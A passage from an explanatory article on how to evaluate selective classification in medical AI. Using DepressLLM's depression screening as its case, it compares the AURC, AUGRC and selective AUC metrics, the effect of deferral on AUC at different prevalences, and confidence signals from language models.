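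Their defence of exclusion does not extend to a confidence threshold, because it requires that whether a result is missing be independent of what the result is. DepressLLM defers a patient when her P is too close to 0.5, so whether her result is missing depends directly on the result. A clinic could reasonably leave out a patient whose recording had failed, but not one whose transcript was processed and gave a P near 0.5.

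### How a few confident errors dominate the AURC

Machine-learning researchers often average performance over all thresholds instead of choosing one. The usual average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average gives too much weight to a few confident errors.

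Selective risk is the number of errors divided by the number of retained patients, which is tiny at the strictest thresholds. If the model's most confident label is its only error, selective risk is therefore 100% when that patient is the only one retained, 50% with two patients and 33% with three. An error in the least confident label affects selective risk only at the final step, when every patient is retained.

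Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the exact weight of each error in a large population:

Weight in AURC = −ln(1 − G)

G is the share of patients about whom the model is less confident. Traub and colleagues propose an alternative, the AUGRC, which weights an error by G itself.

| Patient's position in the confidence ranking | G | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
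|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10% of patients | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Above half | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Above 90% | 0.90 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Above 99% | 0.99 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

An error near the top of the confidence ranking counts 6.6 times as much as one in the middle in the AURC, but only twice as much in the AUGRC. Because of this heavier weighting, a model that makes fewer confident errors can score better on the AURC even if it is worse in every other respect. The weighting could still be defended on the grounds that confident errors are the most dangerous, since nobody will check them.

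Two invented models each label ten patients. Model X makes two errors, in its most and least confident labels. Model Y makes three, in its fourth, fifth and sixth most confident labels. X is more accurate (80% against 70%), and its confidence better separates right labels from wrong ones, with a failure-detection AUROC of 0.50 against 0.43. Yet Y has the better AURC (0.26 against 0.30, where lower is better), because X's error in its most confident label raises its selective risk at every strict threshold.

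Traub and colleagues found a real case of this in a standard dataset of small photographs. One method had a better AURC than another that was both more accurate and better at ranking its errors. A few highly confident errors, out of the second method's 446, accounted for its poor AURC. The photographs behind the most confident errors were ambiguous or mislabelled.

That detail matters for depression because psychiatrists who reviewed confident errors from a variant of DepressLLM usually agreed with the model rather than the PHQ-9 label. If even some of those labels were wrong, the AURC would give the most weight to patients whose labels are among the least trustworthy.

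### What the AUGRC measures

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with what they call generalized risk, which is the number of wrong labels among retained patients divided by the number of all patients. The denominator no longer shrinks as the threshold rises. The AUGRC is the average of this figure over all levels of coverage, and it ranges from 0 to 0.5. For a right-or-wrong label it equals

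AUGRC = (1 − AUROC_f) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½ × (1 − acc)²

where acc is the accuracy for all patients and AUROC_f is the failure-detection AUROC.

To see where the two terms come from, pick a patient at random, then pick a second patient and set the threshold at the second patient's confidence. The AUGRC is the chance that the first patient has a wrong label and the clinic uses it. This can happen in two ways:

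- The first label is wrong and the second is right, which has a probability of (1 − acc) × acc. The clinic uses the wrong label if it has the higher confidence, and the chance of that is 1 − AUROC_f. Multiplying the two gives the first term.
- Both labels are wrong, which has a probability of (1 − acc)². The first has the higher confidence half the time, which gives the second term.

(Traub and colleagues describe the sum as the chance that a random pair contains either two errors or one error with the higher confidence. That chance is twice the AUGRC.)

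Better confidence scores can reduce the first term to zero, but only a more accurate model can reduce the second. Improving either accuracy or the ranking while holding the other fixed always lowers the AUGRC, but not always the AURC. The formula gives 0.10 for invented model X and 0.165 for invented model Y, so X now scores better.

The choice of measure affects published rankings. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of them. They also object to Pugnana and Ruggieri's proposal to average the selective AUC over coverage levels, because that average has the same flaw as AURC.

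The AUGRC, however, does not penalize deferring a patient, so at any one threshold a system can reach a generalized risk of zero by deferring everyone. Averaging over all levels of coverage prevents a developer from exploiting this, but it also gives equal weight to levels that no clinic would choose. Traub and colleagues suggest restricting the average to a relevant range of coverage.

### Recounting DepressLLM's results for all 740 people

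The published percentages for DepressLLM can be used to calculate what happened to everyone in the test group. In the table below, an undetected error is a wrong label that the clinic would use. The last two columns count every deferred patient as wrongly classified (worst case) or correctly classified (best case), following the conventions in the STARD explanation.

| Confidence threshold | Deferred | Undetected errors | Correct, worst case | Correct, best case |
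|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 201 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 239 | 100 | 54% | 86% |
| 0.95 | 655 | 6 | 11% | 99% |

At the highest threshold, the share of people who end up with a correct classification could be anywhere from 11% to 99%. It depends almost entirely on how many of the 655 people the model did not classify are later classified correctly.

The first increase in the threshold removes more errors per person deferred than the second. Moving from 0 to 0.5 defers 239 people, which removes 101 errors (one for every 2.4 people deferred) and discards 138 correct labels. Moving from 0.5 to 0.95 defers another 416 people, which removes 94 errors (one for every 4.4) and discards 322 correct labels.

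Counting every patient can also make the model look better. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, the model classified 85 of the 740 patients and got six wrong. The error rate is 7% among the patients it classified but 0.8% among all 740. A developer could quote just the smaller figure, so the number of deferred patients has to appear beside it.

The AUGRC can also be estimated roughly from the published figures, which divide the 740 people into three confidence bands. Moon and colleagues did not make this estimate.

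| Confidence | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 138 | 101 |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 322 | 94 |
| 0.95 or more | 79 | 6 |

Pairing each of the 539 correct labels with each of the 201 wrong ones makes 108,339 pairs. The correct label is in the higher band in 47,927 pairs, and both labels are in the same band in another 44,680, each counted as half. The total is 70,267, and dividing it by the number of pairs gives a failure-detection AUROC of about 0.65. The first term of the formula is then 0.070 and the second 0.037, so the AUGRC is about 0.107.

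A model with the same accuracy would have an AUGRC of 0.136 with random confidence and 0.037 with perfect confidence. On this estimate, DepressLLM's confidence achieves about 30% of the possible improvement over random confidence. Averaged across all levels of coverage, the number of undetected errors is 79 out of 740 people, compared with 101 for random confidence and 27 for perfect confidence.

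The three bands are coarse, so these figures probably understate how well the model's confidence separates correct labels from wrong ones. They count same-band pairs as half, which assumes that confidence carries no information within a band. Accuracy rises from each band to the next, so it probably rises within bands too. If the model had ranked every correct label above every wrong one inside each band, the AUROC would be 0.85 and the AUGRC 0.066. The real values should lie between these limits and the estimates above, but calculating them would require patient-level results.

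### Deferral as the intended use

Supporters of selective prediction can accept all these counts and still object to the worst-case column, because it treats sending a patient to a clinician as a mistake when the system is meant to do that. Shinkins and colleagues give this objection some support, since they recommend analysing a test according to how clinicians will use it.

The arithmetic also supports them, at least at the lower threshold. The combined system classifies more people correctly than the model alone if the clinician is right about more than 58% of the 239 people deferred at a threshold of 0.5, or more than 70% of the 655 deferred at 0.95. Neither target seems demanding for someone who can ask questions, although the higher threshold requires nearly three times as many appointments.

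Selective risk is also useful to a patient who has just received a confident label, because it measures how often such labels are wrong. Here that rate is 7%, and the other 655 people don't affect it. Traub and colleagues accept this use of selective risk at a fixed threshold and object only to averaging it across thresholds to compare systems.

This reply justifies deferral, provided that the clinician really does see the patients left unclassified. A clinic may have good reasons to use only the confident labels, but the higher AUC (0.904, compared with 0.789) is not evidence that the model has become better at screening the clinic's patients.

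*The Clinical Relevance of Methods for Handling Inconclusive Medical Test Results* (Landsheer, 2018) compares ways of deciding which results to call inconclusive. Some are designed to keep only results with high certainty, and these can exclude large groups of patients. Another sets aside only the least reliable results. DepressLLM's threshold of 0.95 resembles the first approach, and its threshold of 0.5 resembles the second. The case for leaving patients unclassified is much stronger at 0.5.

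### What a fair report would contain

Both sides could work from the same report if it gave the coverage, the number of depressed and non-depressed patients, and the errors at each threshold. Shinkins and colleagues recommend a table with three rows instead of two. For the ten invented patients in the introduction, with a confidence threshold of 0.4, it would look like this:

| Model's result | Depressed | Not depressed |
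|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 2 | 1 |
| Deferred | 1 | 2 |
| Not depressed | 1 | 3 |

If the clinic never contacts the three deferred patients, it finds two of the four people with depression. If a clinician sees all three and judges them correctly, the clinic finds three of the four. A reader can work out both results from these six numbers, but not from the selective AUC of 0.92.

For the 740 Korean participants, Moon and colleagues plot the number of right and wrong labels in each class at a range of thresholds. For the call-centre recordings and the clinical interviews, they describe the threshold's effect only by AUC and don't say how many people the figures of 0.872 and 0.995 are based on.

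Reporting guidelines already require most of what is missing. The EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* includes a diagram of how participants moved through the study and a table of test results against the true condition. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added or modified 18 items for AI systems. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* keeps STARD's item on indeterminate results.

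A depression study might also need a third column for patients whose true condition is unclear. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* describes a nine-cell table that includes one. The two psychiatrists disagreed about four of the 16 patients they reviewed, and a two-column table would have to list each of those four as "depressed" or "not depressed".

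## Does AUC have to rise when fewer patients are classified?

AUC does not have to rise when fewer patients are classified. It rises only if the model ranked the patients left unclassified worse than it ranked the others, and a confidence threshold does not always pick out those patients. Moon and colleagues saw AUC rise with DepressLLM, but on other data the same kind of threshold has lowered AUC while raising accuracy. AUC is most likely to fall when few people have the condition, as is usual in screening.

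Pugnana and Ruggieri define selective AUC as a conditional probability:

Selective AUC = Pr(P₁ > P₀ | both patients are retained)

P₁ is the probability of depression the model assigns to a random depressed patient, and P₀ is the probability it assigns to a random non-depressed patient. In the examples below, a tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

### How one deferred patient changes the AUC

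Patient E, one of the ten invented patients in the introduction, is depressed and forms a pair with each of the six non-depressed patients. If the clinic defers her, six of the 24 pairs disappear.

Whether deferring a patient raises the AUC depends on how well the model ranked that patient. The AUC is the average, across depressed patients, of the share of non-depressed patients each one outranks. Patient E outranks four of the six non-depressed patients, a share of 0.67, which is below the AUC of 0.79. Deferring her alone therefore raises the AUC to 15/18, or 0.83. Patient A outranks all six, so deferring her alone would lower it to 13/18, or 0.72. Deferring a non-depressed patient raises the AUC if the share of depressed patients who outrank him is below the AUC.

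The model can rank a patient well and still give her label low confidence. Suppose a depressed patient has a P of 0.4 and nearly all the non-depressed patients have a P below 0.1. Her label is wrong and her confidence is only 0.2, so a confidence threshold defers her early, even though she ranks above almost every patient who is not depressed.

### What remains at a high threshold

At a confidence threshold of 0.95, every retained patient has a P of at least 0.975 or at most 0.025, so the scores form two clusters at the ends of the scale. Among retained patients, let the sensitivity s be the share of depressed patients in the high cluster, and the specificity c be the share of non-depressed patients in the low cluster. A random pair of one depressed and one non-depressed patient falls into one of four types, depending on which cluster each patient is in.

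| Depressed patient | Non-depressed patient | Share of pairs | Correctly ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High cluster | Low cluster | s × c | Always |
| Low cluster | High cluster | (1 − s) × (1 − c) | Never |
| High cluster | High cluster | s × (1 − c) | Half, if by chance |
| Low cluster | Low cluster | (1 − s) × c | Half, if by chance |

If the ranking inside each cluster is no better than chance, the correctly ordered share is

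sc + ½s(1 − c) + ½(1 − s)c = (s + c) / 2

The selective AUC is then the average of one sensitivity and one specificity, because any decision threshold between 0.025 and 0.975 would give the same labels. An ordinary AUC instead summarises how sensitivity and specificity trade off as the threshold moves across the whole range of scores.

The ranking inside the clusters may be better than chance. Among the ten invented patients, a confidence threshold of 0.4 gave a sensitivity of 2/3 and a specificity of 3/4, which average 0.71. The selective AUC was higher, at 0.92, because the model ordered every pair inside each cluster correctly. But those clusters were wide, with low scores running from 0.04 to 0.25. At a threshold of 0.95, the model would have to order patients correctly using scores as close as 0.01 and 0.02.

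### A specialist clinic and a general practice

Imagine a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are depressed. The model gives each patient one of three scores.

| P | Patients | Depressed | Not depressed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 300 | 30 | 270 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 400 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 0.80 |

The 500 depressed and 500 non-depressed patients make 250,000 pairs. The 270 depressed patients in the top group outrank the 470 non-depressed patients below them, and the 200 depressed patients in the middle group outrank the 270 non-depressed patients at the bottom. If each tie counts as half a correct pair, the total is 209,000 correct pairs and the AUC is 0.836. Any confidence threshold up to 0.80 leaves the middle group unclassified. Sensitivity and specificity among the remaining 600 patients are both 90%, so the selective AUC is 0.90. Accuracy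 rises from 74% to 90%.

Now imagine a general practice where 100 of 1,000 patients are depressed.

| P | Patients | Depressed | Not depressed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 700 | 20 | 680 | 0.94 |
| 0.25 | 290 | 72 | 218 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.60 |

This model is also calibrated. Of the patients with a P of 0.03, 2.9% are depressed, compared with 24.8% at 0.25 and 80% at 0.80. The model ranks 70,800 of the 90,000 pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.787.

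A confidence threshold of 0.55 again defers the middle group. Accuracy rises from 90.6% to 96.9%, but the AUC falls to 0.641. Only 28 depressed patients remain, and 20 of them are in the bottom group, where the model cannot distinguish them from 680 patients without depression. Among retained patients, sensitivity is 29% (8/28) and specificity is 99.7%.

The 72 depressed patients in the middle group explain both changes. The model labelled them all "not depressed", so deferring them removes 72 errors. It also ranked them above all 680 non-depressed patients in the bottom group. Counting ties, each of them outranked 88% of the non-depressed patients, above the average of 78.7%, so deferring them lowers the AUC. Deferring the 218 non-depressed patients in the middle group raises the AUC, but not enough to offset that drop.

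Nearly all the improvement in accuracy comes from deferring 72 of the 100 depressed patients, which leaves a group in which hardly anyone is depressed. A program that labelled everyone "not depressed" would be right for 90% of all patients and 96.1% of the retained ones. The model's accuracy is 0.6 percentage points higher than this program's before the deferral and 0.8 points higher after it.

### Deferring the two classes at different rates

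The specialist clinic defers 40% of patients with depression and 40% of those without it, while the general practice defers 72% and 24%. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) use an earlier result that explains the difference: AUC always rises when a system defers the same share of each class.

A smooth ROC curve that bows towards the top left rises steeply at first and then flattens. Leaving patients with mid-range scores unclassified removes a section of the curve, and the two remaining pieces are stretched to fill the square again. If the same share of patients with and without depression is left unclassified, the pieces stretch by the same factor horizontally and vertically. The new curve then lies above the old one everywhere, so AUC rises. If the shares differ, the new curve is not guaranteed to lie above the old one.

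Guan and colleagues compared a method that minimises the cost of errors with their own, which limits the share of cases left unclassified in each class separately. One of their datasets, abalone, has 335 positive cases and 3,842 negative ones. On this dataset, the first method's AUC fell from 0.847 to 0.784 as the limit on unclassified cases rose from 10% to 30%. At the 30% limit, it left 73% of the positive cases and 27% of the negative ones unclassified, and it identified only 26% of the positive cases it classified. Their own method left 28% of the positive cases and 29% of the negative ones unclassified at that limit, and its AUC rose from 0.866 to 0.893 over the same range.

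Declining to classify positive and negative cases at different rates does not always lower the AUC. On a small hepatitis dataset, the cost-minimising method declined to classify 12% of positive cases and 31% of negative ones at the 30% limit, and its AUC rose. The imbalance is dangerous when the system declines to classify mostly people who have the condition.

### The same test at a different prevalence

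The two invented clinics differ in their models as well as their prevalence. To isolate the effect of prevalence, we can apply the specialist clinic's test to a group where only 10% are depressed. The test still places 54% of depressed patients in its top group, 40% in the middle and 6% at the bottom, and these percentages are reversed for patients without depression. Only the probabilities need recalculating, because a patient with the same result is less likely to be depressed when depression is rarer.

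| P | Patients | Depressed | Not depressed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 492 | 6 | 486 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 400 | 40 | 360 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 108 | 54 | 54 | 0 |

The AUC for all patients is still 0.836. Every pair used to compute the AUC contains one patient from each class, so the class sizes don't affect it. This is one reason *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects the common advice to avoid the AUC when a condition is rare.

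Selective AUC does change with prevalence, because prevalence affects confidence, and confidence determines which patients are classified. Confidence is now lowest for patients in the top group. Deferring them lowers the AUC from 0.836 to 0.722, whereas the same test reached 0.90 in the specialist clinic. A confidence threshold of 0.9 would leave only the bottom group, where everyone has the same score and the AUC is 0.5.

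Yet the first of these deferrals may be sensible, because half of the 108 patients in the top group are depressed and a clinician's time is probably best spent on them. The selective AUC falls because the calculation no longer includes the patients whom the model singled out correctly. A fall in selective AUC therefore doesn't prove that a clinic is deferring the wrong people.

### What happened on nine datasets

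Pugnana and Ruggieri tested the usual confidence rule on nine datasets, none of them clinical. Six cover loans and credit, one (Adult) covers income in the United States census, and two contain pictures of cats and other things. The rule ranks cases by the larger of P and 1 − P, which gives the same order as DepressLLM's formula. The table shows the selective AUC when the researchers aimed to classify 99% and 75% of cases.

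| Dataset | Positive cases | AUC at 99% | AUC at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDS2 (loan default) | 1.8% | 0.585 | 0.536 |
| GiveMe (financial distress) | 6.7% | 0.861 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-10-cat (cat or other image) | 10.0% | 0.915 | 0.905 |
| CSDS1 (loan default) | 14.4% | 0.675 | 0.613 |
| UCICredit (credit-card default) | 22.1% | 0.772 | 0.695 |
| LendingClub (loan repayment) | 22.5% | 0.984 | 0.990 |
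| Adult (high income) | 24.6% | 0.928 | 0.958 |
| CSDS3 (loan default) | 25.3% | 0.850 | 0.858 |
| CatsVsDogs (cat or dog) | 50.0% | 0.985 | 0.983 |

AUC fell clearly on GiveMe, CSDS1 and UCICredit. The drop on CSDS2 could be due to chance, since its test set has only about 230 positive cases. Actual coverage sometimes missed the target, but on GiveMe it was close, at 75.6%.

GiveMe shows the same pattern as the invented general practice. People who later ran into financial distress made up 6.7% of the test set but only 2.1% of the retained cases, so the rule deferred about 76% of them, compared with 24% of people overall. Accuracy rose from 94.2% to 98.0%, but labelling every retained person "no distress" would have been 97.9% accurate.

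Prevalence alone doesn't predict whether AUC will rise. Adult and UCICredit have similar shares of positive cases, and the rule retained about half of those cases in each, but AUC rose on Adult and fell on UCICredit. On Adult, 16.9% of the retained people had high incomes and the model mislabelled only 5.0% of retained people, so it must have classified most of the high earners correctly. On UCICredit, 14.3% of the retained people defaulted and the model mislabelled 12.8%, hardly better than if it had predicted no defaults at all. Most of the retained defaulters were people the model had predicted, with high confidence, would not default.

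The difference seems to come from how good the models were before any threshold was applied. A strong model gives many positive cases a P near 1, so they remain classified at a high threshold. When a condition is uncommon, a weak model rarely detects enough evidence to give a P far above 0.5. The threshold then removes the positive cases it ranked best and leaves its worst mistakes, which are positive cases with a P near 0.

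There is also some clinical evidence that AUC can fall when fewer patients are classified. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested three models that classify patients' conditions from more than one type of data. For one condition, selective AUC was far lower than ordinary AUC with all three models (0.560 against 0.856, 0.584 against 0.899, and 0.602 against 0.900). For another, it was higher with all three, for example 0.804 against 0.761. The selective figures are very uncertain, with a spread of 0.18 around the 0.560. Poor calibration can't easily explain the falls, because all three models were better calibrated on the condition where AUC fell than on the one where it rose.

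### Choosing the deferred patients by their effect on AUC

A system can choose which patients to leave unclassified with the aim of raising AUC. Pugnana and Ruggieri prove three propositions about when this works.

By Proposition 1, deferring a depressed patient raises the AUC if the share of all patients whose P is no higher than hers, including herself, is at most the AUC multiplied by the share of patients who are not depressed. This is because, even in the most favourable case for her, where everyone below her is non-depressed, she outranks a smaller share of the non-depressed patients than the average depressed patient does.

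By Proposition 2, deferring a non-depressed patient raises the AUC if the share of depressed patients who rank above him is at most the AUC minus 1/n₊, where n₊ is the number of depressed patients.

A clinic doesn't know who is depressed, so it can't apply either test directly. Proposition 3 combines the tests into a band of scores. A depressed patient satisfies the first test if their score is below the band's upper limit, and a patient who isn't depressed satisfies the second if their score is above the lower limit. The clinic can therefore defer anyone between the two limits without lowering the AUC, whether or not they are depressed. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a wider band might also raise the AUC. The guaranteed band may contain fewer patients than the clinic wants to defer.

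The AUCROSS algorithm turns this into a procedure for any model that produces probabilities:

1. Divide the training data into five parts. Train the model on four parts and score the fifth, rotating until every case has a score from a model that never saw it.
2. Use these scores and the true labels to calculate the AUC and the two limits of the band. Repeat the calculation on two random halves of the data and blend the results, which makes the limits less sensitive to chance.
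3. Find the midpoint between the limits. Widen or narrow the band around it, counting equal numbers of cases on either side, until it contains the share of cases to be deferred.
4. Train the final model on all the training data, and defer any new case whose score falls inside the band.

AUCROSS gave a higher AUC at 75% target coverage than at 99% on eight of the nine datasets. On GiveMe, the AUC rose from 0.868 to 0.904, whereas the usual rule had lowered it to 0.738 at 75%. On UCICredit, it rose from 0.772 to 0.809. The exception was CIFAR-10-cat, where AUCROSS also classified 94.5% of the images instead of the target 75%.

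Pugnana and Ruggieri also searched for the best band using the true labels of the test cases, which no real system would have. On GiveMe, AUCROSS came within 0.001 of that band's AUC at every coverage level. The largest gap on any dataset was 0.019, again on CIFAR-10-cat.

### The price of a higher AUC

At 75% target coverage on GiveMe, AUCROSS had an accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 98.0% for the usual rule. Much of this gap arose because AUCROSS kept the share of positive cases at 6.7%, compared with 2.1% under the usual rule, which made its retained group harder to label correctly. The loss of accuracy is more serious on Adult, where ordinary confidence already worked well. AUCROSS mislabelled 9.3% of retained people there, compared with 5.0% for the usual rule, and its AUC was barely higher (0.963 compared with 0.958).

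In the invented general practice, AUCROSS would centre its band near the border between the two lower groups, where P rises from 0.03 to 0.25. Suppose the practice defers 145 patients from each side of this border, which keeps coverage at 71%, and the ranking inside each group is random. The first two columns below use a decision threshold of 0.5. The last column uses a threshold lowered to the border, so every retained patient above the band gets the label "depressed".

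| | Usual confidence rule | Band at the border | Band at the border, lower decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective AUC | 0.641 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
| Accuracy among retained patients | 96.9% | 92.4% | 82.1% |
| Depressed and flagged | 8 | 8 | 44 |
| Depressed and deferred | 72 | 40 | 40 |
| Depressed and wrongly cleared | 20 | 52 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 2 | 2 | 111 |

If the decision threshold stays at 0.5, moving the band raises the AUC, but the practice wrongly clears 52 depressed patients instead of 20. The practice now uses labels for 145 people in the middle group, a quarter of whom are depressed. With the lower decision threshold, it wrongly clears 16 people but flags 111 who are not depressed.

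A selective AUC of 0.792 does not distinguish between these two outcomes. It measures how well the model ranks the retained patients, which is what a practice needs if clinicians work down a ranked list. If the practice acts on the labels instead, the usual rule is easier to defend because it defers the patients whose labels are least reliable. Its low AUC is then a poor reason to abandon it, although the 72 depressed patients it defers still need to be seen.

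### Later and related work

Shrikumar, Alexandari and Kundaje (2018) arrive at similar bands by a different method in *A Flexible and Adaptive Framework for Abstention under Class Imbalance*. They point out that 0.5 is not the natural centre of uncertainty when one class is rare. If one patient in ten is depressed, a calibrated model with no information about a particular patient should give her a P of 0.1. Confidence calculated from the distance to 0.5 would be 0.8, even though the prediction reflects only the prevalence.

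Their method uses calibrated probabilities in place of new patients' unknown labels. A patient with a 0.25 probability of depression counts as a quarter of a depressed patient and three-quarters of a non-depressed one. This lets the algorithm estimate the AUC after leaving patients in any given band of scores unclassified, and it chooses the band that gives the highest estimate. These estimates are only as accurate as the calibration.

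On a genetics task in which about a third of cases were positive, declining 30% of cases raised the AUC from 0.811 to 0.859 with the paper's method and to 0.842 with the usual rule, which declines the cases whose P is closest to 0.5. The usual rule therefore produced most of the gain at this prevalence. Declining the cases whose P was closest to the prevalence gave 0.858, so most of the remaining gain came from moving the centre of the declined band from 0.5 to the prevalence.

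The difference was larger on photographs used to grade diabetic eye disease. Performance was measured with weighted kappa, which scores agreement with the true grades after allowing for chance. Leaving the 30% of photographs with the least confident predictions unclassified lowered kappa from 0.810 to 0.752. Choosing which photographs to leave unclassified by their estimated effect on kappa raised it to 0.892. Like AUC, kappa depends on the whole set of predictions, so removing the least certain ones can lower it.

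Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. On seven datasets, the rarer class made up no more than a quarter of cases. When the methods aimed to classify 70% of cases in these datasets, the rarer class's share of the classified cases was less than half its original share for 11 of the 18 methods. It stayed close to the original share only for AUCROSS and PLUGINAUC, a simpler version that sets its band from held-out data.

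In the benchmark, ordinary confidence still reduced errors on average, even though it often left out the rarer class. Pugnana and colleagues divided each method's error rate by that of a program that always chose the more common class, which removes the illusory gains described above. Across the two-class datasets, this ratio fell from about 0.49 at 99% coverage to 0.36 at 70% for ordinary confidence, one of the two best results.

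Some researchers avoid the problem by letting the system decline to order a pair instead of declining to classify an individual. Shen, Yang and Gao did this for AUC in 2020, and *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank* (2025) applies the idea to ranking, with a limit on how often the system may decline. A search engine can reasonably leave two results unranked. But the same patient can belong to one pair that the system orders and another that it declines, so a clinic can't use the method to decide which patients to send to a clinician.

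### What this means for DepressLLM

Moon and colleagues used a questionnaire cutoff of 5 for their threshold results, which classed 37.9% of the Korean participants as depressed. The other two test groups were closer to an even split, with 48.3% positive among the workers in VEMOD and 54.5% in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. All three published rises in AUC therefore come from groups balanced enough that the usual confidence rule has a good chance of raising AUC.

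At a cutoff of 10, the positive shares drop to 15.2%, 17.4% and 30.2%. The first two are closer to the share a clinic would find among ordinary medical patients. At this cutoff, DepressLLM's AUC for all 740 Korean participants was 0.835. That is well below the AUCs for Adult and LendingClub, where the threshold helped, and slightly below the AUC for GiveMe, where it did harm.

Raising the cutoff from 5 to 10 can only lower a person's P or leave it the same, so fewer people will have a P near 1 and more will have a P near 0. At a confidence threshold of 0.95, a larger share of the people retained would then be those the model predicts are healthy. Coverage might well increase, and accuracy would probably look excellent. But the few depressed people retained could be mostly those the model had wrongly classified as healthy with high confidence, as on UCICredit.

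CSDS3's AUC stayed at 0.850 when coverage fell, although a quarter of its cases were positive. DepressLLM's selective AUC could still rise if the model gives a P near 1 to enough of the people who score 10 or more. Any result would be uncertain, because only about 112 of the 740 test participants would count as depressed even before the threshold removed anyone.

Moon and colleagues could settle the question for their own participants by repeating the threshold analysis at the higher cutoff. The most informative figures would be the share of each group, depressed and non-depressed, that the model deferred at each threshold. If the two shares were similar, we would expect AUC to rise. If the model deferred most of the depressed participants and few of the others, high accuracy would mainly reflect how few depressed participants were left to classify.

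## Does a language model's confidence pick out its mistakes?

DepressLLM's confidence score separates its right labels from its wrong ones better than chance but far from perfectly, with a failure-detection AUROC probably between 0.65 and 0.85. This score comes from one formula. Developers can get a confidence score from a language model in several other ways, and two scores for the same answers can differ greatly in how many mistakes they detect.

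### Where a confidence score comes from

| Signal | How a developer computes it |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage along with its answer |
| Answer-token probability | Ask for a one-token label, such as 0 or 1, and read the probability the model gave it |
| Summed score probability (SToPS) | Add up the probabilities of all PHQ-9 scores on each side of the cutoff |
| Entropy | Measure how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible scores |
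| Margin | Subtract the probability of the second most likely score from that of the most likely one |
| Agreement | Ask several times, with some randomness or with reworded prompts, and count how often the answers match |
| Self-check | Show the model its own answer and read the probability that it replies "True" instead of "False" |

Stated confidence and agreement can be used with any model, although measuring agreement takes several model calls per patient. The other signals need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) could get these probabilities from only two of the nine models they tested in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*.

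Entropy needs a formula. Moon and colleagues define the confidence based on it as

Confidence = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of score s, and K is the number of possible scores, which is 28 for the PHQ-9. The result is 1 when the model puts all its probability on one score and 0 when it gives all 28 the same probability.

These signals can disagree about the same prediction. Suppose the questionnaire cutoff is 5 and the model reads two invented transcripts.

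| | First transcript | Second transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted scores | 0.20 on each score from 10 to 14 | 0.50 on 4, 0.45 on 5, 0.05 on 6 |
| SToPS confidence | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Entropy-based confidence | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Probability of the top score | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Margin | 0.00 | 0.05 |

For the first speaker, the model puts all its probability on scores above the cutoff but spreads it across several of them. For the second, it gives the two labels about equal probability. Entropy, the top score's probability and the margin all rank the second prediction as more confident, because they measure certainty about the exact score. A clinic that used any of them would defer the first speaker when it should defer the second.

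### DepressLLM's three signals

Moon and colleagues compared stated confidence, answer-token probability and SToPS on the 740 held-out participants. As they raised the threshold on stated confidence, the AUC among retained cases fell. Answer-token probability did better, and SToPS had the highest AUC at every threshold. SToPS also beat answer-token probability on the call-centre recordings and the clinical interviews.

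The comparison favours SToPS in two ways. The answer-token figures come from a version of the model that predicted yes or no, and its AUC was lower even before a threshold was applied (0.774 against 0.789). The same threshold may also retain different numbers of people under the two signals. A model that assigned 95% confidence to nearly everyone would keep most of the 740 at a threshold of 0.95, whereas SToPS kept 85. A fairer test would retain the 85 most confident cases under each signal and count the errors.

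Counting errors would also show whether stated confidence identified the model's mistakes. AUC can fall while accuracy rises, so the decline in AUC doesn't prove that it failed to. The decline does show that stated confidence didn't help select patients the model could rank well.

### Is DepressLLM right as often as its confidence implies?

At a confidence threshold of 0.95, every retained case has a P of at least 0.975 or at most 0.025, so a well-calibrated model should label at least 97.5% of these cases correctly. DepressLLM labeled 92.9% of its 85 retained cases correctly, making six errors instead of about two. If the true error rate were 2.5%, six or more errors would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The 95% interval for the accuracy, about 85% to 97%, also ends just below 97.5%.

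The same check works for the less confident cases.

| Confidence | Accuracy if calibrated | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 50% to 75% | 58% |
| 0.5 to 0.95 | 75% to 97.5% | 77% |
| 0.95 or more | at least 97.5% | 93% |

The middle row's accuracy of 77% is barely within its range. It would fit a calibrated model if almost everyone in that band had a confidence just above 0.5. If their confidence were spread evenly across the band, a calibrated model would have got about 86% of the labels right, or some 36 more than DepressLLM did. DepressLLM therefore seems overconfident over much of its confidence range.

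Errors in the questionnaire do not justify the model's overconfidence. Moon and colleagues trained the model on PHQ-9 scores, so P estimates the chance that a person will score 5 or more, whether or not they are depressed. If some people who sound depressed report few symptoms, a calibrated model would be less confident in its predictions for people who sound like them.

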